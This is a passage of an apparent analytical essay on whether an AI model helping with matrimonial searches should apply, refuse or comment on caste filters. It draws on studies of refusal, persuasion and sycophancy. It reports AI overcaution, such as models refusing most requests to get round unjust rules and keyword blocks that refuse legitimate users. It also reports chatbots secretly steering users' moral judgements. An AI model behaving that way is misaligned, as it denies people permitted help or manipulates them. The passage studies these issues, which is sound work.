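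Emens agrees that some of these preferences come from prejudice, but doesn't think outsiders should judge the people who have them. Members of a dominant group may prefer their own because they expect to feel understood, because their parents will be pleased or because they fear their children would face discrimination. She thinks it can be impossible to separate such reasons from stereotypes, even for the person who has them. *It's Not Just a Personal Preference* (2020), a chapter in the textbook *College Ethics*, is more critical, arguing that racialised attraction often amounts to wrongful discrimination.

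Emens and Bedi disagree about whether an unjust pattern makes each choice within it wrong, but it matters more for an assistant that both look beyond the person who is choosing. Emens would keep lawsuits out of people's love lives but wants governments to change the things that determine who meets whom, such as segregated housing. Bedi wants the public to take an interest in how dating websites work. An assistant that searches for spouses also determines who meets whom, so even if nobody should judge the user, it may still be right to judge the assistant's part in the search.

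### How complicit is the assistant?

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that the blame for contributing to a wrong depends on three factors that can be assessed separately: how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and how responsible the contributor is, which includes what they knew. These factors multiply, so someone who makes a tiny contribution, or contributes to a trivial wrong, deserves little blame. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds further blame. An AI model may not be something that can be blamed, but the people who decide how it responds can be, so the assistant's complicity is best understood as theirs.

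The assistant can be complicit only if the user does something wrong. If a user rules out Dalits because he thinks they are beneath him, he is acting on contempt, which is plausibly wrong. If another user wants someone from her own community because she misses its festivals, it is hard to say that she wrongs anyone, and if she doesn't, the assistant can't be complicit. It may still contribute to the pattern that Ambedkar describes, but the caterers at her wedding also contribute to it.

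How essential the assistant's contribution is depends on the site and the request. On a site with a caste menu, the assistant saves the user a few clicks. It contributes much more if the site has no caste field and it has to guess people's castes from their surnames, or if the user asks for "any upper caste" and it has to supply the ranking. In Lepora and Goodin's account, an unnecessary contribution can still count if it might have been necessary had things gone a little differently, so an assistant is not cleared just because the site also has a menu.

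When the assistant runs the query, it excludes the other candidates from the results without anyone else having to act. It contributes much less directly to a marriage within the caste, because many people must make many decisions before two people marry. The assistant is therefore more deeply involved if the wrong is refusing even to consider Dalits than if it is marrying within one's caste. The user can also remove the filter later, which makes the assistant's contribution less serious than most contributions to a wrong.

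An assistant normally sees a user's caste preference but not the reason for it. Emens quotes the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who made a similar observation about readers of personal advertisements, who see "the racial signals but not the motives behind them". Kennedy wrote to some of the advertisers to ask about their motives, and the first to reply believed that "Aryans" were superior and had to band together. A developer deciding how the assistant should handle all such requests can be sure that some come from contempt and others from fear or homesickness, even if it can't tell which are which. In some requests, such as "No Scheduled Castes", it is also clear who is being excluded, whatever the motive.

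A general-purpose assistant is unlikely to share the user's aim. Its developer wants satisfied customers and would be just as pleased if they married across caste. A business set up to keep a community marrying within itself is more likely to share that aim.

The case against applying the filter is weak when a user makes an ordinary request for matches from his own caste. There may be no wrong to any individual, the assistant contributes little, and the developer doesn't share the user's purpose. The case is stronger when a user wants to exclude Dalits and the site provides no way to do it, because the wrong is more serious, the assistant makes it possible, and the user has made clear whom he wants to exclude.

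### Would someone else do it anyway?

Defenders of full compliance can reply that a refusal would change nothing, because the user would set the filter himself or go to another assistant. They are often right about the consequences. If the filter menu is on the next page, the 820 people are no better off when the assistant declines.

But people don't usually accept this excuse. A man who buys stolen phones can't defend himself by pointing out that the thief knew other buyers. If the excuse worked for him, it would work for each of the others, and no buyer would be responsible. Someone who could be replaced makes less difference to what happens, but he still takes part in it.

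If the filter is so easy to find elsewhere, a user whose assistant declines to apply it loses little, so the reply doesn't show that the assistant should apply it. The reply doesn't apply at all when the assistant does something no menu can do, such as inferring caste from thousands of surnames or sorting unfamiliar communities into upper and lower.

One model may serve millions of people, so its developer's decision about caste filters can affect far more marriages than a single matchmaker's. Scale doesn't make any single search worse, because a million caste searches exclude the same people whether one model or 20,000 matchmakers carry them out. But suppose that one in a hundred people who ask for a caste filter would marry outside their caste if they saw the right person. A matchmaker with 50 such clients a year affects one marriage every two years by applying the filter without comment.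 A developer whose model serves ten million such users affects 100,000. Even if 95% of those 100,000 would have set the filter by hand, the developer's decision still affects 5,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why "it makes no difference" is a better defence for a matchmaker than for the developer of a popular model.

Matchmakers also vary in how strictly they follow a family's instructions. Some will mention a nice young man from another community whom the family might like to meet. If a single model replaced all matchmakers and always applied the filter without comment, these chance suggestions would disappear.

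Scale also strengthens the case for restraint. A matchmaker who disapproves of caste and won't filter by it imposes her opinion on a few dozen families, who can go to someone else, while a developer that does the same imposes its opinion on millions of people, many of them in a country where its staff have never lived. The number of users therefore makes the decision more important but doesn't settle it.

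### Three users

The first user is a Brahmin man who asks for "any community, but no Scheduled Castes". Emens notes that seeking a particular group tends to look less troubling than avoiding one. She compares a woman who ticks only "Hispanic" on a dating site with the same woman ticking every box except "African American". The Brahmin man is avoiding a group. He can't say that he wants to share a language or a cuisine, because he accepts communities with whom he shares neither. His request also meets Bedi's condition, since it reinforces the existing hierarchy.

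He might want the filter only because he fears what his uncles would do to a Dalit wife. He is also entitled to turn down anyone. But that doesn't entitle him to the assistant's help, and the case for applying the filter without comment is weak. He may not need so strict a filter either, since some of the Brahmin families studied by Dugar and colleagues replied to Scheduled Caste grooms.

A woman from a community of a few thousand families might ask for the filter because she worries that its dialect will die out. Her request excludes far more people than the Brahmin's, but it doesn't single out anyone as inferior. Emens finds the wish to preserve a culture through marriage easier to separate from racism when it comes from a subordinate group. A small community isn't necessarily a subordinate one, though, and a few thousand wealthy Brahmin families might be guarding their status as well as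 their dialect. Ambedkar's argument also applies to her, because her community stays closed in the same way as any other caste. On balance, an assistant has good reason to help her and would contribute little to any harm.

The third user is a Dalit woman who asks for Dalit men because she doesn't want to spend her life with in-laws who look down on her. An assistant that applies her filter is helping her avoid a wrong that other people might do to her. Emens counts the wish for a family that feels safe from a hostile world among the good reasons for marrying within a group. Bedi makes a similar allowance for a black person who dates only black people to challenge racist ideas of beauty.

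Ambedkar wanted Dalits and other Hindus to intermarry, and her marriage to a Dalit won't contribute to that. But in "Castes in India" he wrote that some groups closed the door, while others "found it closed against them". Her group was shut out, and it would be perverse to make her responsible for ending that exclusion at the risk of her own happiness. She might be just as happy with a man from another caste whose family would welcome her, but a profile marked "caste no bar" doesn't establish that they would, since it may reflect his views and not his family's.

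The wording of a request is often enough to distinguish the Brahmin's case from the two women's, even when the motives are hidden. An assistant that always complies ignores the wording and helps all three users equally, which suits the two women but is hard to defend for the Brahmin.

### What happens to the 820

In the worked example, the caste filter hides 300 of the 480 people who would accept the user. Each of those 300 loses one possible match, probably without knowing it. The filter also hides 520 people who lose nothing, since they would have turned him down.

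The number of people a filter hides is a poor guide to how serious it is. Suppose 150 of the 820 are Dalits, and 60 of those don't mind which caste they marry into. If the user asks for "No Scheduled Castes" instead of "only my caste", the assistant shows him 850 profiles and hides 150. This removes 60 people who would have accepted him, compared with 300 under "only my caste". The second filter is far milder by that count, but everyone it removes belongs to the group that others have shut out for centuries.

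Applying the original filter gives the user exactly what he asked for, which respects his authority to choose but doesn't help him choose well. Because intercaste marriage is so rare, he might reasonably assume that people from other castes wouldn't consider him. He would be wrong about 300 of them, and an assistant that returns the 180 profiles without comment leaves that mistake uncorrected. He might still want the filter if he knew. But if he was filtering because he expected to be turned down, he would want to know about the 300.

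## Should the assistant refuse?

Refusing to filter by caste returns the 300 hidden people to the results only if the assistant still runs the rest of the search. It could instead refuse the whole task or object only to certain wordings, and the user would get a quite different result in each case.

### Three ways to refuse

If the assistant refuses the whole task, the user in the example gets no profiles, either of the 180 people of his own caste or of the 300 others who would have considered him. He also gets no help with age, education and city, which nobody objects to.

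The assistant could instead drop the caste condition, tell him so, and search on his other criteria. He then gets all 1,000 profiles. If he still wants only his own caste, he has to pick out those 180 profiles himself. At 20 profiles a page, he has to read 50 pages instead of 9.

Of the 1,000 people he now sees, 520 would turn him down over his caste. The assistant could remove them by checking their stated preferences, leaving 480. But then it would apply caste filters for 520 strangers while refusing to apply his. If it ignores their preferences too, it sends him to people who will reject him. He may only find that tedious, but a Dalit woman in his position could face repeated insults.

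The narrowest refusal covers only exclusions such as "No Scheduled Castes". Someone who asks for "only my caste" still gets the 180 profiles from that caste. If 150 of the 820 profiles from other castes are Dalits, as before, a man who asks to exclude Dalits gets all 1,000 profiles instead of 850. But he can get around this by listing the communities he would accept. If the profiles come from 40 castes, six of them Scheduled, listing the other 34 gives him the same 850 profiles.

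To close that gap, the assistant has to look at which castes a condition leaves in. It can't object whenever no Dalits remain, because a Brahmin who asks for Brahmins also removes all 150 of them. The long list is different because it admits almost everybody else. The developer has to draw a line somewhere between one caste and 34, and any exact number will be arbitrary.

The refusal has to be open, whichever form it takes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how language models decline requests, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified responses by what the model did, because models often do something different from what they announce. If an assistant quietly dropped the caste condition, the user would think that everyone on his list shared his caste. He might write to a family on that basis, and both he and the family would be embarrassed when he found out.

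### What a refusal achieves

The simplest reason to refuse is that the assistant then takes no part in excluding people by caste, even if the user later excludes the same people himself. Refusing to set a menu field avoids only a little complicity, while refusing to rank castes avoids more.

An assistant that refuses also tells the user that caste isn't an ordinary search condition like city or height. There is some evidence that people take such cues from chatbots. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans rated chatbot responses to requests that might or might not be harmful. The chatbot's response strongly predicted what participants thought was ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive behind the request. If that holds for caste, an assistant that applies the filter without comment also influences what users consider acceptable.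 But the participants were judging how a chatbot should behave, and a user could accept that his assistant won't filter by caste without changing his view of caste. Ambedkar expected criticism to achieve little as long as people believed that their religion required them to marry within the caste.

Refusing might also spare Dalit candidates the indignity of having a machine sort them. This argument is weak when candidates have filled in a caste field themselves, because the database only compares two entries. It is stronger when a model has to guess their caste. *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (Christopher, MIT Technology Review, October 2025) reports that Dhiraj Singha, who comes from a Dalit neighbourhood in West Bengal, asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application. ChatGPT gave him the surname Sharma, which people associate with high castes, apparently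 because his email address contained an "s". An assistant that sorted marriage candidates this way would judge some of them by a caste they don't have. It could avoid that by refusing to infer caste, while still using the caste field where there is one.

### Where the user goes next

If the assistant refuses, most users can still set the filter on the site's search form, but they miss anything useful the assistant might have told them about the 300.

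Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen. The nearest evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who used the logs of 15 older models to test whether people stop chatting after a refusal. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case. Thirteen comparisons, each covering one model on one set of chats, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of those Kireyev found users who kept retrying the request.

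The logs don't record where the departing users went. A person looking for a spouse has more reason to persist than someone who asked a chatbot an idle question, so most would presumably use the site's filter or try another assistant. Suppose 100 people ask for their own caste and the assistant drops the condition. Eighty-five set the filter by hand, ten browse the mixed list first, and five move to a matrimonial site that serves only their caste. The refusal has widened the search for the ten but narrowed it for the five, who can no longer come across anyone from another caste even if they change their minds.

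These numbers are invented, but they show why refusal is hard to get right. When the user can apply the caste filter himself with one click, refusing barely inconveniences him and protects almost nobody. If assistants ever replaced the search form, refusing would change who meets whom, but it would also remove the only practical way for him to make a choice he is entitled to make. In both situations, searching without the caste condition is better than refusing the whole task, because the user can still find people of his own caste in the list with some effort, and he sees other people along the way.

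The randomness that made Kireyev's comparison possible is also a problem for any policy that relies on the model to refuse on its own. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, a user who tries four times has a 34% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9⁴), so the policy would stop only users who give up.

### People who need the help

Some users want the filter because they are afraid of their relatives. If the assistant refuses the whole task, a woman in this position gets no help with a search she may be under pressure to finish. If it drops the caste condition, it shows her 820 men she can't safely be seen considering.

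The developer could make an exception for anyone who mentions danger. But a woman in danger would have to disclose it in a chat her brother may be reading, and other users would soon learn what to type to get the exception. When Zheng and colleagues gave nine models a motive with each request, the models changed their responses considerably, although they could not verify the motive. Some abuse of the exception may be tolerable, since a man who lies to get the filter could have used the search form to do the same thing.

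A readiness to refuse could also hurt people trying to escape a caste rule. A daughter might ask how to meet men of other castes without her parents finding her profile. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting round rules that didn't deserve obedience, because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, or the case deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, so they often refused despite having done so. A family's ban on marrying outside the caste is the same sort of rule. A model trained to be warier of caste in general might refuse both the parents who want the filter and the daughter who wants to avoid it.

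An assistant may also refuse some users more often than others who make the same request. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* (2026) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put short biographies before test questions. One of the three models declined to answer far more often when the biography suggested little education or a foreign background, and one sometimes took a patronising tone with less educated users. All three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) are out of date, and the questions were about science and common misconceptions. Still, a developer that adopts a refusal policy for India should check whether a user in a small town, writing in her second language, gets the same answer as a graduate in Mumbai.

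### Is it paternalistic to protect someone else?

A refusal meant to protect the people a filter excludes isn't paternalistic towards the user. To check that this is the developer's real reason, suppose the filter would make the user perfectly happy. If the developer would still refuse, it isn't refusing for the user's own good.

That answers the charge of paternalism, but the developer still substitutes its own moral judgement for the user's. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral and ethical judgements that reflect values a system was programmed with or learned. If a matchmaker won't search by caste, the family knows her and can argue with her, and may even persuade her. A user who argues with an assistant doesn't reach anyone who decided the rule.

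Unless the law settles the matter, the developer needs a strong reason to overrule someone on a question this private. A request that excludes only Dalits is a strong enough reason, but general disapproval of caste doesn't seem to be when a user simply asks for partners from his own community.

A refusal can be paternalistic towards the people it is meant to protect. If a Dalit woman asks for Dalit men and the assistant declines because caste filters harm Dalits, it overrides her choice for the good of a group that includes her. The case of the man who asked for "No Scheduled Castes" is subtler, because dropping his condition keeps 150 Dalit profiles in his results after he has said he doesn't want them. Sixty of those people don't mind which caste they marry into, and might consider him because they don't know what he asked for. The developer has to guess whether they would want him to see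 their profiles, because nobody has asked them. Some might be glad of the chance to change his mind, and others might prefer that he never found them.

### What models do when caste comes up

Current assistants would probably refuse few requests to filter by caste, although no published study seems to have tested this directly. Models have carried out related tasks. For example, Naik and colleagues had them rate how well a bride and groom of different castes would suit each other.

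For the MIT Technology Review investigation, Christopher worked with Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate who researches AI safety, to test how OpenAI's models associate castes with human qualities. Their test was inspired by fairness studies from Oxford and New York University, and they ran it in Inspect, a testing framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. They reported widespread caste bias in GPT-5, which then powered ChatGPT, and in the video generator Sora. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* gives examples of the kind of sentence completion the test used. Asked to finish "The sewage cleaner is", ChatGPT-5 often answered "Dalit", and asked who was clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin".

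The same article reports an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude, the assistants made by xAI, Google and Anthropic. In one test, all three received a request to name "the person doing manual scavenging", which means removing human waste by hand. India has outlawed the practice, but it continues. None of the assistants refused or warned that the prompt described a discriminatory practice. Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", and Valmiki is a surname historically tied to communities forced into sanitation work. The article contrasts this with the safeguards the same models apply to many other discriminatory prompts. The audit is small and describes individual answers without giving rates.

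A model that completes a stereotype with "Dalit" supplies the prejudice itself, whereas a user who asks for a caste filter has already stated the condition. A developer could sensibly want its model to refuse to complete the stereotype but still apply the filter. The tests do suggest that models refuse caste discrimination less reliably than other kinds, so a developer that wants its assistant to decline caste filters would have to train or instruct it to. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 since the investigation, and newer models may behave differently.

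### Partial help instead of a flat no

Researchers use "over-refusal" for a model's habit of declining requests it should have answered. Users dislike most kinds of refusal, particularly moral ones. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other responses. But popularity isn't a good test here, because a man who wants to exclude Dalits will prefer the assistant that lets him. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred full compliance even when playing someone with a malicious motive.

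That experiment is more useful for choosing between ways of refusing. Each participant read a request and a motive, saw a prepared response and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration, which gave 3,840 ratings. The responses ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to full compliance. Partial compliance, as the researchers call it, ranked second, behind full compliance, and cut the negative reaction by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

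The partial compliance tested in the study was deliberately vague. It gave general information without admitting that it was holding anything back, so the finding does not support openly dropping the caste condition and searching on the rest. In a marriage search, the equivalent would be a mixed list that the user took for a filtered one. Openly dropping the condition is closer to redirection, the study's term for declining a request and offering something related. Participants liked redirection better than a flat refusal but less than the vague answer. Honesty therefore makes users less satisfied than vagueness would, but here it matters more than that loss of satisfaction.

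Models seldom carry out only part of a request. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and 4% of the responses carried out part of the task, while 17% carried out all of it and 77% none. Safety filters blocked the rest. Of the responses that didn't comply, 39% gave some alternative help. But these prompts covered topics like violent crime, where a model usually can't separate an acceptable part of the request from the rest. In a marriage search it can do this easily, because age, education and city are already separate fields.

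These refusals were harshly worded. The model objected on ethical grounds in 70% of them, gave no reason in 23%, and cited its own rules in only 6%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. If assistants refused caste filters in the same style, they would tell the woman who is afraid of her brother that her request was wrong, and they would not apologise. A neutral sentence such as "This search doesn't use caste" would spare her that, but users would no longer be told that filtering by caste is objectionable, and telling them so was one of the reasons for refusing.

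Explaining a refusal may help less on a matrimonial site than elsewhere. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Explanations made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. The system refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, and people may react differently to moral reasons. But refusals of caste filters would be frequent on a site like Jeevansathi, where by the company's count more than half of users still make caste a strict condition, and someone who searches every week would get the same explanation each time.

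### Why a list of forbidden words fails

The cheapest way to enforce a refusal is to block any message about marriage that contains a word such as "caste", "Dalit" or "SC". It would stop many of the wrong people:

| Message | Who might send it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "How many profiles here rule out Dalits?" | A researcher studying discrimination | Blocked |
| "Show me people who ticked 'caste no bar'" | Someone hoping to marry across caste | Blocked |
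| "I'm Dalit. Whose families would welcome me?" | A Dalit user | Blocked |
| "Only Iyer girls, please" | A father who wants his own community | Allowed |
| "A girl from a good family" | A parent who means caste but doesn't name it | Allowed |

Adding caste names to the list would catch the father's request, but there are thousands of them and many are also surnames, so the assistant would start refusing people for giving their own names.

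An assistant that treats the word "Dalit" as a problem can also delete it from the writing of people who chose to describe themselves that way. In the audit described by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, researchers asked models to polish an email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". Gemini kept the surname and deleted "Dalit". Claude deleted the word from one woman's professional biography but kept it in another's. If a Dalit man asked for help with his marriage biodata, an assistant could delete the same word and remove an easy way to deter families who would reject him.

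A developer that wants the assistant to refuse exclusions would do better to have it check the search conditions than the user's wording. The assistant has to turn the message into conditions anyway, and "No Scheduled Castes" becomes something like `caste NOT IN (Scheduled Castes)` however politely the user phrases it. The researcher's search returns a count and no candidates. For the person open to any caste, the condition is `caste_no_bar = true`, and for a Dalit woman looking for Dalit men, it is `caste IN (Scheduled Castes)`. The assistant can run these three searches and refuse only the exclusion.

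This works only where the site has a caste field. If the model reads the profiles itself, the condition stays in ordinary language, so there is no query to inspect. The developer has to rely on the model to interpret "a good family" correctly and refuse the request every time.

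## Should the assistant comply but say something about caste?

An assistant can apply the filter and still tell the user about the 300 people he isn't seeing, ask why he wants the filter, or tell him he shouldn't want it. In each case the assistant complies and comments, but it assumes something quite different about him.

### Four kinds of remark

Any of these replies could accompany the 180 profiles he asked for:

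| Kind of remark | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Fact | "Your caste filter removed 820 of the 1,000 profiles that fit your other criteria." |
| Offer | "Another 300 people fit your other criteria and say caste does not matter to them. Shall I include them?" |
| Question about reasons | "What matters to you about caste? If it's language or food, I can search for that directly." |
| Moral judgement | "Filtering by caste helps to keep an unfair system going. I'd encourage you to reconsider." |

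An assistant that states the number assumes only that the user may not know it and might care about it. But 520 of the 820 would turn him down, so the number would make him think he was giving up far more than he is.

The offer avoids this by counting only people who might accept him. His preference may be softer than he made it sound, and if it isn't, he can decline in one word. The wording has to stay neutral, though, as in "Shall I include them?" Asking "Would you like to try a fairer search?" would be what Li and colleagues, in their classification of refusals, call a "normative suggestion", which presents an alternative as morally better than what the user requested.

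Asking for reasons assumes that users are willing to explain themselves to a company's software and that their reasons are the ones that count. A mother looking for a match for her son can give only her own reasons. Still, questions may help people think. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI gave its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. A preference isn't a logical error, so the experiment is only weak evidence that questions would help here.

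A developer could model the question on the chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which is instructed to help people separate what they know from what they assume, without pressing them to change their minds. It must also keep to two or three sentences and avoid repetitive questions. In a marriage search, the assistant might ask, "Do you know that your parents would object, or are you assuming it?"

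An assistant that adds a moral judgement assumes that the user has a bad reason and hasn't heard the case against caste, which few adults in India can have missed. Unless it pays attention to who is asking, it would also lecture a Dalit woman who wants a Dalit husband so that her in-laws won't look down on her.

### Two matchmakers and their clients

In April 2026 Oendrila Kapoor, founder of the matchmaking company The Date Crew, wrote on LinkedIn about a client who wanted "Brahmins, Rajputs, upper caste profiles only". The client was 32 and ran a fashion label, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Upper caste’ or earning over ₹80 LPA*. Kapoor asked whether she would reject a man of another caste who had the right income, values, lifestyle and family. The client said she would be fine with him if he earned at least 80 lakh rupees (8 million) a year. When Kapoor asked why she had a caste filter,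 she replied, "I don't know. My parents wouldn't agree otherwise."

The first question changed the search. An assistant that took the original request literally would have used a condition like `caste IN (upper castes)`. After her answer, the condition becomes:

`caste IN (upper castes) OR income >= 8,000,000`

The original filter would have hidden men she was willing to meet. Her second answer suggests her parents were the people to talk to.

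Kapoor then judged the client in the post, concluding that she cared about social rank rather than values or compatibility, since money could make up for caste. Kapoor may be right, but a client with no interest in rank could have given the same two answers if her parents would accept a rich man of another caste. An assistant that moralises after reading one typed sentence has much less evidence than Kapoor, who had at least talked to the client.

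This is one story, told by the founder of a company that benefits from the publicity, and the reports don't include the client's version. It shows that a question can reveal a strict-sounding filter to be negotiable, but not how often that happens or whether this client met anyone she would otherwise have missed. According to The Free Press Journal, Kapoor says that such requests are far from rare and that she often asks clients this question, so she must have heard many other answers and chosen to post this one. The experiment by Dugar and colleagues, in which higher-caste families discriminated less against better-paid grooms, is stronger evidence that people trade caste against income.

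Three months earlier, another founder of the same company got a very different response when he criticised a client. ABP Live's *Matchmaker Roasts Bengaluru Woman’s ‘No Bengalis, Biharis’ Checklist For Groom* reports that Ayushmaan Kapoor mocked a woman who earned more than 60 lakh rupees a year and had ruled out men from several states. He compared her search to browsing flats on a property site and suggested that she wanted a husband to parade at Diwali parties. Many readers defended her. One wrote that a matrimonial website's job is to meet its customers' requirements, and that it isn't "a best friend trying to find her friend a soulmate".

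Most of the comments Hindustan Times quoted on the April post lamented the role of caste and money in marriage, and none defended the client. Readers may have found a regional checklist more acceptable than a caste one, or they may have disliked the ridicule. Journalists selected the comments in both cases, so neither set shows what most readers thought. But the defence of the woman in Bengaluru also applies to assistants, because someone who asks for a list of profiles hasn't asked for an opinion of her character.

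Both clients also had their private requests turned into public posts. An assistant that asks for reasons will record which users object to which castes, and why. Users should be able to skip the question, and the company should tell them whether it keeps the answers.

### Do moral remarks change anyone's mind?

Nobody seems to have tested moral remarks about caste on people searching for a spouse. The closest evidence on wording comes from Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*. They asked 158 people in the US to imagine going against advice they had decided to follow, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. It told them bluntly that they should not do it, politely suggested an alternative, or let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself. Participants rated the message on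 scales from 1 to 7:

| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Slip and correction | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite message did best on all three measures, though participants found it rather boring. Half-hidden disapproval annoyed people about as much as open disapproval, so an assistant can't avoid resentment by only hinting that caste filters are wrong. Few people got very angry, even at the blunt message. But the participants were role-playing people who already accepted the advice, so a user who sees nothing wrong with a caste filter might react more strongly.

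Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied the wording of moral criticism. Their 200 participants read posts by people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong, and compared two replies that both said they were. One reply had been reworded to show more understanding of the poster's view. The rewording raised ratings by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for human-written replies, but by only 0.13 for AI-written replies, which were gentler to begin with. Participants also thought the posters would be more likely to listen to the gentler replies. But the participants were judging criticism of somebody else, and the posters had asked for a verdict, unlike a user who wants a list of profiles.

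Softening a remark can also change its content. When Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, the models also sided with the user more often. This effect largely disappeared when the models wrote their reply first and then reworded it. A developer could likewise decide the content of the remark before its wording, so that "300 people" doesn't become "a few other options".

A remark can influence people without giving them a good reason. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT gave arguments for or against the sacrifice depending on how they worded the question, and its advice influenced participants' judgements. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice had an effect even when it came with no argument.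 Bad arguments may still put people off. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted badly justified moral advice.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, but had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. If the same is true of caste, a moral remark would be least likely to sway people who reject Dalits out of disgust, the people it is mainly meant for.

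Any effect may also be short-lived. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in military decisions, found that people shifted towards a recommendation but often went back to their initial preference after hearing something different. The parents of most users who read one sentence about caste will tell them something different. Criticism can also backfire. According to *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on replies to hateful posts, some studies found that the replies reduced further hate and others found that they encouraged it.

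Concrete information may do more than disapproval to change a user's attitude. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people felt less hostile towards political opponents after talking to a chatbot that represented the other side. This chatbot was no friendlier than a control chatbot that discussed cats and dogs, but it gave people much more information that contradicted stereotypes. An AI model scored the chatbots on both qualities, and findings about political party may not apply to caste. Still, the result is a reason to prefer the offer to the moral judgement, because the offer can correct a user's mistaken expectations about other castes.

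### Do users want to hear it?

People generally like an AI that agrees with them, even when the agreement does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher. A developer that trains its assistant on user ratings will therefore tend to teach it not to criticise anyone.

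The experiment had no neutral AI, so it can't show whether agreement made people more stubborn or disagreement made them less so. Cheng and colleagues note that a neutral reply can work as implicit approval, and applying a caste filter without comment may work the same way.

Some users want an assistant to challenge them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports complaints that ChatGPT didn't push back when people behaved badly. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines LGBTQ+ people's views on AI advice about health and relationships. Some participants disliked having a "yes man", while others valued the validation, often because they had nobody else to talk to.

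These people were seeking advice or emotional support. If a user asks, "Is it wrong to care about caste?", the assistant can give a moral answer without preaching because the user asked for one, but a request like "Show me Reddy grooms" doesn't ask for a moral opinion.

### If remarks work, are they manipulative?

Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their reasoning. The better an assistant is at changing minds, the more its developer has to worry about manipulation.

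AI systems can be very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

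The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

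These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI was instructed to persuade. One sentence in a marriage search would probably have far less effect. A developer could seek a larger effect by having the assistant argue at length, but that would risk manipulation. A user who asked for profiles and received dozens of claims about caste might change his mind without a fair chance to assess them, and false claims might be about as persuasive as true ones.

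He might not notice the influence either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. Initially lenient participants became stricter, moving from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and initially strict ones became slightly more lenient, moving from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants were unaware of its influence. This is indirect evidence from a small, young sample. But the chatbot could push people in either direction, so a business that wanted its members to marry within their caste could use the same method.

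A service that hopes to encourage marriages across caste should say so. Disclosing this may not be enough to protect users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that people can see an AI differently after a warning and still be influenced by it. Keeping the assistant's remarks about caste short and factual is a better safeguard.

### When information becomes pressure

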